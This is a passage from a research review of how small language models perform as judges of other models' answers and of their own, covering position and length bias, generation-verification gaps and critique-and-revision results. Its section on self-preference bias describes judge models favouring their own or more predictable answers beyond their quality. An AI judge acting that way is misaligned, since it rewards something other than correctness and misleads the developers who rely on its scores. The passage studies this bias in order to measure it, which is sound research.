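| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 86% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 88% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 87% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 66% | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 82% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
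| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 84% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 87% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 | 88% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Size makes a much bigger difference when judges score summaries without a reference. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B are only two points apart with a reference, but without one the larger model's correlation with human experts is more than twice as high. The two judges with 1 billion parameters or fewer have almost no correlation with the trusted scores in either test. A model that can compare an answer with a key may still be unable to grade one without it. Llama-3.2-3B is right 82% of the time with a reference, but its summary scores are nearly unrelated to the experts'.

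Phi-4 leads the reference-based test when it gives quick verdicts and has the highest correlation on SummEval, but it ranks ninth of 16 on MT-Bench, at 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, which shares its base model but always reasons before it answers, ranks first at 0.57. Laddha and colleagues suggest that checking an answer against a reference and assessing overall quality are overlapping but distinct skills, and that longer reasoning helps more with assessing quality.

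The MT-Bench ranking deserves some caution. A rank correlation from 80 conversations has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, although averaging over two large models and two students should reduce it somewhat. The Qwen judges may also do well partly because one of the two trusted scorers is a Qwen model. A more basic problem is that each correlation covers one answer per question, so it may reflect only which questions get good answers. Thresholded scores can also mislead. When Laddha and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or 5 as "good", Qwen2.5-1.5B gave most conversations similar scores, so it agreed with the large models 70% of the time despite a correlation of 0.02.

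### Choosing between two answers to the same prompt

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of choice that produces a preference pair. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources, each pair responding to the same prompt, and asked 21 judge models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters which answer was better. The labels are human preferences in most sources and verdicts from AI models or benchmark designers in the rest. Cao and colleagues measured accuracy on 11,765 pairs with a clear winner, so guessing would score about 50%.

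Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 48% at 0.8 billion parameters to 59% at 2 billion, 64% at 4 billion, 67% at 9 billion and 71% at 27 billion, but the versions with 122 and 397 billion both scored 69%. The other two small judges, versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored 59% and 65%. The smallest judge scored below 50% partly because Cao and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as errors.

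The best judge, Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, reached only 73% accuracy. Many of these labels record one person's choice between two acceptable answers, which no judge can predict reliably. Qwen3.5-9B does fairly well relative to Kimi-K3, with about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. But a loop whose judge was as accurate as Qwen3.5-4B would train on data with 36% of the pairs labelled the wrong way round.

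To find out why judges disagree, Cao and colleagues also asked them to compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they usually agreed about which answer had more of a given attribute. In one example, all 19 judges in the comparison found the same home-workout plan more specific, but they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better. Agreement was much weaker on correctness. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 66% of the time on which answer had the more correct final result and 64% on which was more factually accurate. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

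Part of the small judges' shortfall comes from how they weigh the attributes they compare. Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the preferred answer from a judge's attribute comparisons, with separate weights for each source. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 64% to 69% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 67% to 72%, without changing either model. However, fitting the weights requires outside labels, and the judge must be queried 174 times per pair to cover the full set of attributes, because it compares each one in both orders.

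Agreement with human preferences can also overstate how well a small judge detects errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on several sets of answer pairs. The smallest judge, Qwen 3 8B, picked the human-preferred answer in 81% of 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, against 85% for the best judge. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, it scored 65% and the best judge scored 96%. Adjusted for chance agreement, its JudgeBench score is 0.29, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

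Size alone doesn't explain the gap on JudgeBench, since two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, scored only 66% and 67%. But the choice of benchmark matters, because a developer who validated Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench would think it nearly as good as the strongest judges. They might then use it to label solutions to math problems, where it would be wrong about a third of the time.

### Position and length bias

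The order in which two answers appear can affect which one a judge prefers, a problem called position bias. Researchers test for this by swapping the order, showing the judge the same pair once with answer X first and once with answer Y first. If the judge picks X both times, its choice did not depend on the order. If it picks the first answer both times, it has chosen X once and Y once, and neither verdict shows which answer is better.

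The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. A judge that always picks the first answer has a flip rate of 100%, but a high flip rate can also come from noise, because a judge that tosses a coin has a flip rate of 50% with no preference for either position. To separate bias from noise, Norman and colleagues took the share of verdicts across both orders that favored a given position and subtracted 0.5. The absolute difference is 0 for the coin-tosser and 0.5 for the judge that always picks the first answer.

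Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, at 0.192. If it never declared a tie, this means it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed at 0.125, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 0.002. Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.057, was less biased than the newer GPT-5.4, at 0.083. Qwen 3 8B is the only judge in the study known to be a small model, so these figures can't establish a trend among small models. It also gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, which illustrates that a judge can be consistent because it keeps favoring the same position.

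Two of the smaller judges in JudgeProfile, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, were even more biased. When comparing attributes, they picked the second answer about 80% of the time in either order. A judge that does this can choose the same answer in both orders in at most 40% of comparisons. The two models made a clear and consistent choice in only 17% and 11% of comparisons, against 27–64% for the other 19 judges. Cao and colleagues therefore left both models out of their main analysis of agreement. They asked for overall verdicts in only one order, so any position bias in those verdicts also affects the accuracy figures for all 21 judges.

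The harm from position bias depends on how the software orders the answers. Suppose a judge goes by position on 40% of pairs and picks the better answer 80% of the time on the rest. With random ordering, 68% of its labels are correct, because the position-based choices are right half the time. But if the software always put the newer model's answer second, a judge that preferred the second position would favour the newer model. Running both orders and discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts avoids this, but it doubles the number of judgments and would leave very little data if the judge were as inconsistent as the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Loops that score answers one at a time, as Yuan and colleagues did, avoid position bias because the judge never sees two answers in the same prompt.

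Length bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality, affects both kinds of loop. A swap test cannot detect it because swapping the answers does not change which one is longer. Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge and 0.001 for Qwen 3 8B, whereas studies from 2023 had found substantial effects.

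That is encouraging, but the measure doesn't separate bias from merit. A judge that correctly prefers longer answers because they are more complete will also show a positive correlation. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answer tended to be the more verbose one in one of their sources and the less verbose one in another. A correlation near zero could therefore hide a bias towards length on prompts where the shorter answer is better. A more direct test would be to pad an answer with repetition and check whether the judge's score rises.

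### Telling models apart and telling answers apart

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, measured how sharply judges distinguish between models, using only the judges' own verdicts. They extended the Bradley-Terry model with a number $\gamma_k$ for each judge $k$, called its discrimination:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers model } i \text{ to model } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k\,(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

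Here $s_i$ is the overall quality of model $i$, which the method estimates together with the $\gamma_k$ values. A judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero chooses almost at random, while a judge with a high value reliably prefers the better model even when the difference is small.

Discrimination, or how reliably a judge prefers the better model, was only loosely related to the judge's size. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.80, close to the 1.88 of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. If one model is better than another by one unit, these judges prefer it 86% and 87% of the time, respectively. Marin-8B scored just 0.12, which gives 53%. The gap was wider on UltraFeedback, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.30 and Kimi K2 scored 2.23. GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters, scored below Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets. Xu and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone is a poor predictor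 of discrimination and that training methods probably matter a great deal.

A judge with high discrimination can still judge poorly, because the quality scores come from the same panel of judges. If most of the panel prefers confident answers, for example, a judge that strongly prefers them will appear to discriminate well. Xu and colleagues warn that $\gamma_k$ measures sharpness relative to the fitted ranking, not correctness.

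The statistical model also gives a single quality score to each answering model rather than scoring each answer, a limitation that matters more for self-reward loops. When both answers come from the same model, as they always do in a self-reward loop, $s_i - s_j$ is zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every judge, whatever its discrimination. A judge that can tell GPT-4's answers from those of an early 13-billion-parameter model may be relying on differences in fluency, formatting or general knowledge that mostly don't exist between two answers from the same model.

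Judging other models' answers also avoids shared mistakes. A model that has learned a false statement may write it in an answer and then accept it when judging that answer. A judge with different training is more likely to recognise the error. Benchmarks built on other models' answers therefore don't measure the effect of shared mistakes, or self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. SLMJury includes one case of self-judging, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both a student and a judge. But Laddha and colleagues averaged its verdicts on its own solutions with those on Qwen2.5-32B's, and the prompt included a reference that it could use to catch mistakes it would otherwise have shared.

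## Tests of models judging their own answers

Song and colleagues had models score their own answers and measured the generation-verification gap, which is the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers they scored highly.

### Measuring the gap on school mathematics

The models answered 1,320 test questions from GSM8K and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and then judged each one. Song and colleagues used base models in the main experiments because instruction tuning can make models harder to compare. Each prompt included four worked examples, since base models don't reliably follow instructions.

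The tests compared three ways of judging. In multiple-choice judging, the software reads the probability that the model's next word would be "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", and keeps either the top-scoring answers to each question or every answer above a fixed cutoff. In written judging, the model justifies its verdict in up to 50 words and ends with either a yes-or-no decision or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance, so five rounds reduce 32 answers to one.

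The table shows GSM8K results for some of the 21 models, with all gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the relative gap for written scores, where the gain on each question is divided by the room left for improvement.

| Model | Accuracy | Multiple choice, top fifth kept | Written yes or no | Written score of 8 or more | Tournament | Relative gap, written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
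| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | +2.7 | +1.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | +4.6 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.1 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +4.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +3.2 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | +3.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | +5.3 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.3 | 10.0% |
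| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | +4.7 | +2.4 | +2.0 | +3.9 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | +2.4 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +2.2 | 14.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | +2.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | +3.2 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 | 1.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | +4.9 | +4.0 | +3.4 | +5.7 | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.3% | +4.6 | +3.4 | +2.1 | +4.8 | 7.0% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.0% | +7.5 | +2.3 | +3.6 | +7.8 | 14.3% |

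Song and colleagues measured a negative gap for Qwen-1.5 0.5B in six of eight settings, but positive gaps for Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B in seven of the eight. They write that small models cannot improve themselves and that the gap was zero or negative for all three under nearly all methods, but their figures support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. With written verdicts, however, all three models gained less than one point, and gaps of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

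Most models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters gained a little accuracy. Qwen-2 7B rose from 76.4% to 78.4% when it kept only the answers it had scored 8 or higher. If all questions were equally hard, a judge could achieve this by accepting right answers 1.12 times as often as wrong ones. Phi-4, which was given the reference answer, accepted right answers about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. The 1.12 figure somewhat understates Qwen-2 7B's judgement on questions it only sometimes gets right, because filtering can't change its accuracy on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Generous scoring is part of the problem. In every model Song and colleagues checked, the most common score was 10 out of 10.

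Even these gains may be somewhat overstated. Song and colleagues chose the cutoffs that worked best, which requires an answer key, though they found that similar cutoffs suited most models. They also prompted the model to mark down any solution that lacked a set phrase introducing the final answer, so some of the gain could come from rejecting badly formatted answers, which is much easier than finding arithmetic errors.

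The judging method can matter more than the model. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points with multiple-choice judging but gained with written verdicts and with the tournament. Llama-3.1 8B gained 4.6 points when it kept the top fifth of its answers to each question, but lost 2.3 when it kept every answer with a probability above 0.7. A fixed cutoff fails if the model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, whereas taking the top fifth depends only on how the model ranks its answers to each question.

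Different methods of self-judging make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points with multiple choice and 2.8 with written scores, but 7.7 when an answer had to pass both. However, Qwen-1.5 0.5B still lost accuracy whenever multiple choice was one of the filters.

### Compute and parameter count

The raw gap shows no clear trend with model size. Among the Qwen-2 models, the gap under written scoring was 2.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 72 billion. But the larger model was already right 82% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The relative gap, which adjusts for this, rose from 10.0% to 14.3%.

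Song and colleagues report that the relative gap under written scoring rises steadily with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. The gap clearly rises overall within each model family, but unevenly. Qwen-1.5 7B has a smaller relative gap than Qwen-1.5 4B. A straight line through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models would put the 13-billion-parameter model at about 3.6%, twice its measured value.

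Parameter count is a worse guide because it doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on. Llama-2 7B and Qwen-2 7B are about the same size, yet their relative gaps are 0.4% and 13.7%. Meta trained the Llama-2 models on about 2 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen-2 7B on about 7 trillion, which took roughly three and a half times the compute of Llama-2 7B. A limit on self-judging based on parameter count would apply equally to both models.

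Compute doesn't fully explain the relative gap either. Training Llama-2 70B took nearly three times as much compute as training Qwen-2 7B, but Llama-2 70B has a slightly smaller relative gap. The two families differ in the quality and mix of their training data, and Song and colleagues don't expect the slope to be the same in every family. When all the models in a family are trained on the same amount of text, ranking them by compute or by parameter count gives the same order. The evidence for compute over parameter count therefore comes from comparisons between families, where data could account for much of the difference. Either way, a small model trained on more and better text can be a much better judge than an older one of the same size.

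The trend is also less reliable for the instruction-tuned models that developers commonly use. It disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5. The chat versions of Llama-2 did show it, but there were only three of them. Song and colleagues expected noisier results because instruction tuning differs between models and sometimes already includes a round of self-improvement, as it did for Llama 3.1. A developer can't predict an instruction-tuned model's gap from a curve fitted to base models, and would have to measure it on questions with known answers.

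### Stronger judges and stronger answerers

When a model judges its own answers, the judge and the answerer improve together. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues had every model in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families judge the answers of others in its family. For a given answerer, the gap grew with the judge's compute. It shrank for a given judge as the answerer became stronger, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. When a small model judged a larger one, the gap was not always positive.

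When a stronger model judges its own answers, it judges better, but its mistakes are also harder to catch. The rising relative gap suggests that, on school mathematics, the improvement in judging modestly outweighs the added difficulty. A model's success at catching a weaker model's errors will usually overstate how well it can catch its own.

### Trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions. Under multiple-choice judging, none of the 21 models gained more than about 0.8 points. Qwen-2 7B answered only 29% of the questions correctly, so it had plenty of room to improve, but its gap was 0.8 points with one cutoff and slightly negative with another. Qwen-1.5 14B lost up to 2 points.

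On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, no model with 14 billion parameters or fewer gained more than 0.6 points, even though checking a completed grid only means making sure that no number repeats in a row, column or block. Qwen-2 72B went from 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen mathematics being checked during pretraining, but not Sudoku.

The Sudoku results are weaker evidence about the small models' judging than about the 72-billion-parameter model's. Most of the small models solved only about 1% of the puzzles, so even a judge that doubled the chance of a right answer would add only about one percentage point. A fairer test would have each model judge equal numbers of right and wrong grids.

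### Earlier studies of self-judging and size

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested how well base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers in trivia, word prediction, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gave to (A).

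Larger models were better at judging their own answers on almost every task. Answers that a model rated as more than 50% likely to be right were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Without worked examples, though, this rating, called P(True), was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 70%, say, were not right about 70% of the time. Giving the model 20 worked examples mostly fixed the calibration but did little to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped more, at least on tasks with short answers.

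These results compare answers to different questions, so they may partly reflect which questions the model finds easy. Kadavath and colleagues also trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict from a trivia question alone whether it would usually get the question right. Its AUROC was 0.86, which shows how large this effect can be. But such a prediction can't help to choose between two answers to the same question. This may be why Kadavath and colleagues found encouraging results on trivia while Song and colleagues, who filtered the answers to each question separately, found almost no gain.

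Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied written criticism in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, whereas Kadavath and colleagues studied scores. They trained five OpenAI models on human examples of summarising a passage, criticising a summary and revising it. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

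Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious faults. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their summaries, while small ones showed no improvement. The researchers compared models by their prediction error after fine-tuning, because differences in pretraining data made comparing parameter counts misleading. The results therefore don't show how many parameters a model needs before its critiques become useful. The researchers also found no clear evidence that the models' ability to write critiques was catching up with their ability to tell whether an answer had a flaw. A model may give a bad answer a low score and still fail to explain what is wrong with it.

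Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported the most pessimistic of the early results in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. They had base models from Google's PaLM-2 family and Meta's LLaMA families judge 3,234 answers to mathematics, programming and factual questions. Half the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. On mathematics and factual questions, every model of medium size or smaller performed about as well as guessing. On programming, even the largest PaLM-2 model scored only 54%.

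When the PaLM-2 models judged their own answers, accuracy rose with model size on mathematics, but accuracy stayed near chance at every size on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can detect a calculation error by rechecking its answer, whereas a model that has learned a misconception will write it and then approve it.

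Luo and colleagues made their test deliberately hard. For mathematics and factual questions, they chose wrong answers that contained the model's most common mistake, favouring those with longer reasoning. They also chose questions on which the right answer and the most common wrong one came up about equally often. An ordinary sample of a small model's answers contains many cruder errors. But a good judge would be most useful on questions like the ones they chose, since filtering has little effect when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. They also found that judging was less accurate on questions where the model's answers were inconsistent.

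Their conclusion that only large models judge better than chance has not held up as a general rule. Song and colleagues found gains on school mathematics with models as small as 1.5 billion parameters. The two studies' results are closer for Llama-2 7B, which gained only 0.3 points with written scores. The PaLM-2 results are hard to compare with later ones because Google never published the models' parameter counts, so the size of the "medium" model is unknown.

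Later studies have supported other early findings. All three early studies found that larger models judge their own answers better on at least some tasks, and Song and colleagues found the same for mathematics. *CriticEval* (2024) also reports that larger open models write better critiques. Kadavath and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found that weaker models' answers are easier to judge, and Song and colleagues' cross-judging experiment later confirmed this. Factual questions have remained difficult whenever a model has had to pick out its own right answers.

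### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson and colleagues seem to contradict this last result, since their models learned to recognise invented facts before they could recall them. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "generation-verification gap". Song and colleagues use the term for the accuracy gained by filtering, while Davidson and colleagues use it for the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them.

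A model can check answers much more accurately than it produces them and still gain nothing from filtering. For example, a model that answers 5% of questions correctly and rejects every answer scores 95% at checking, 90 points above its answering accuracy, but filtering leaves it with no answers. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting balanced accuracy. However, the wrong answers they supplied may be easier for a model to reject than its own mistakes, which it may judge more plausible.

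Davidson and colleagues also tested how long models retain the ability to recall facts and the ability to recognise them. They trained the models on 150 invented facts, each in ten different wordings, and then on unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to recall the invented facts. Their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models and those trained on the invented facts for longer.

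A self-reward loop is also a form of continued training, so it could have a similar effect on facts that its prompts don't cover. A model might still approve a correct answer that it no longer writes, and filtering could not bring that answer back. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this or measure filtering of a model's own answers. They found that the gap between recognition and recall could open or close without any sign in the training loss, so a developer would have to test each ability separately.

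### Self-preference bias

Self-preference bias is a judge's preference for its own answers beyond what their quality justifies. Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers doesn't measure this bias, because a strong model's answers often are better.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore used human preferences as the standard. They took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people had already voted for one of the two, and had eight models judge pairs that included their own answers. They averaged each judge's scores over both orders to reduce position bias. Their measure is

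$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge agrees} \mid \text{people prefer its answer}) - P(\text{judge agrees} \mid \text{people prefer the other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Two small models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also showed a clear bias. Vicuna-7B's bias was close to zero, and three other models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had slightly negative values.

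A small model may show little bias because its verdicts have little to do with either the quality of the answers or who wrote them, so the low values don't mean that small models are fair judges. For example, a judge that tosses a coin agrees with people half the time in both cases and so has a bias of zero.

A high value can be misleading too, because people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people vote wrongly 10% of the time. They will prefer GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs and the other answer in 18, but in 9 of those 18, GPT-4's answer is better. A judge that always picks the better answer would agree with people in 81 of the 82 pairs and 9 of the 18. Its measured bias would be 0.49, almost the same as GPT-4's, although it has no bias. The example is plausible, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs in this study.

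Researchers can use questions with an answer key to separate a judge's bias toward its own answers from a justified preference. If a judge accepts its own wrong answers more often than equally plausible wrong answers from other models, the difference can't be due to quality. For open-ended answers, researchers can ask other judges of similar ability to compare the same pairs. If they also prefer the first judge's answers, those answers are probably better, and only the first judge's additional preference for them counts as bias. Shared tastes among the judges would still distort this comparison.

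Wataoka and colleagues propose that self-preference arises because models favour predictable text. They measured predictability by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B, the 12-billion-parameter oasst-pythia and several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models all favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. For most judges with available data, this preference was about as strong when neither answer was their own.

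This makes familiarity a plausible cause, but the evidence is a correlation. Predictable answers may also differ from unusual ones in tone, length or subject, and Wataoka and colleagues didn't change an answer's perplexity while keeping its content the same. They also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias.

If the explanation is right, it matters for self-reward loops even though every answer comes from the same model. The judge would favour the answer it found most predictable, and training would make that answer even more likely. That amounts to the sharpening described by Huang and colleagues, which helps on a question only if the most likely answer is a good one. Developers could check for the effect by having the judge score several wrong answers to the same question. If the more predictable ones consistently score higher, the judge is rewarding something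 other than correctness.

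## Experiments on critique and revision

The tests above measured how well models judge existing answers. In a critique loop, the model must also write a replacement, which becomes the final answer even if it is worse than the original. Revision can therefore lower accuracy even when the model judges better than chance.

### Repairs and damage

Revising an answer has four possible outcomes. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. Accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes right (a repair) or a right answer becomes wrong (damage), so revision helps only if repairs outnumber damage. If $p$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $D$ the share of right answers that it damages, then

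$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)R - pD$$

If revision repairs a fraction $R$ = 30% of wrong answers and damages a fraction $D$ = 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 40% accuracy gains 16 points, but a model that starts at 90% loses 1.5. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of $p = R/(R+D)$, about 86% in this case. A small model's low accuracy therefore leaves more room for revision to help, as long as the model can repair some of its mistakes.

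The acceptance rates $r$ and $f$ set a baseline. Suppose the model replaces only the answers it rejects, and each replacement is a fresh attempt. Then $R = (1-f)p$ and $D = (1-r)(1-p)$, and the change in accuracy is $p(1-p)(r-f)$. As with filtering, accuracy rises whenever $r$ exceeds $f$. With the selective judge from earlier ($r = 0.8$, $f = 0.4$), a model that is right 90% of the time gains 3.6 points.

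When a model revises an answer, its prompt contains both the old answer and the critique, and either can mislead it. Unfounded criticism can make the model abandon a right answer, and seeing a wrong answer can make it repeat the mistake. If the selective judge's model spoils half of the right answers it rejects and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls from 90% to about 83%. A drop in accuracy after revision can come from bad judging, bad rewriting or both.

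### Early results with large models

Much of the early optimism about self-correction came from experiments that used an answer key to request revisions only when the first answer was wrong, so revision could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated such experiments with and without the key, including on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Without the key, the model reviewed every answer, wrote feedback and answered again, for up to two rounds.

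| Model | Test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

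The gains with the answer key are weak evidence of the models' ability to correct themselves. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed among the remaining options whenever its answer was wrong would fix half its mistakes in two rounds. Guessing alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

The accuracy lost when models revise without the answer key depends partly on how the request is worded. Llama-2 70B fell to 43.5% on GSM8K when asked to report any serious problems in its answer, but only to 58% when asked to verify the answer and explain. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a request to reconsider leads the model to switch to one of them. Some of GPT-4's losses may be noise, since it answered only 200 questions per test and a two-point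 drop is four questions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. One ignored the number of model calls, since a single round of critique and revision takes three. When several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers on GSM8K, they reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In the other comparison, the revision request supplied instructions that should have been in the first prompt. On a task that requires a text to include a set of given words, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. But when the researchers stated the requirement explicitly in the first prompt, first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

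*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2024) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. The models generally struggled to find logical mistakes but could correct a mistake once they knew where it was. This suggests that the problem was more poor judging than poor rewriting.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction from a model's own prompted feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. These tasks include listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check one name at a time, and making 24 from four given numbers, where it only has to redo the arithmetic. They also found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, and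 after fine-tuning on large amounts of data.

The third conclusion applies to some small models, including SelFee, one of the systems in the survey. SelFee consists of Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 178,000 examples of feedback written by ChatGPT. It shows that small models can learn to revise from a larger model's criticism, but not that they can write useful criticism on their own.

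Newer large models do better than the early results suggest. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them without answer keys. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65%, correcting 32.5% of all its answers and making 2.1% wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94%, and revision made none of its correct answers wrong.

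Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, are weaker evidence of self-correction. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 13.5% to 20% after revision. It changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17% of its wrong answers, which produced a net gain because so few of its answers were right initially. Random guessing would score 20% on questions with five options, so replacing poor answers with guesses could have had a similar effect.

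The SAT result may not hold for small models. In tests by Song and colleagues, these models gained almost nothing from judging their own Sudoku grids.

### Revision by small models

Some small models avoid making their answers worse during revision mainly by not changing them. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures separately how often models keep right answers and how often they fix wrong ones. Deepseek-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct rarely changed an answer, so they kept most of the right ones and fixed few of the wrong ones. Llama3-8B-Instruct fixed more wrong answers but kept fewer right ones. Models that scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other. Differences in how readily models revise would produce this pattern even if no model judged answers better than the others.

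*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, 2026) has the largest set of results for small models and covers 29 open-weight models in total. Each model answered a question, then was given its answer back and told to check it. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and Corr2Cause (whether a list of correlations supports a causal claim). The table gives percent accuracy before and after revision for the 13 small models that took all three tests.

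| Model | Parameters (billions) | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 | 82.3 → 81.8 | 87.3 → 88.6 | 80.8 → 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 84.2 → 84.1 | 10.2 → 3.9 | 84.8 → 84.6 |
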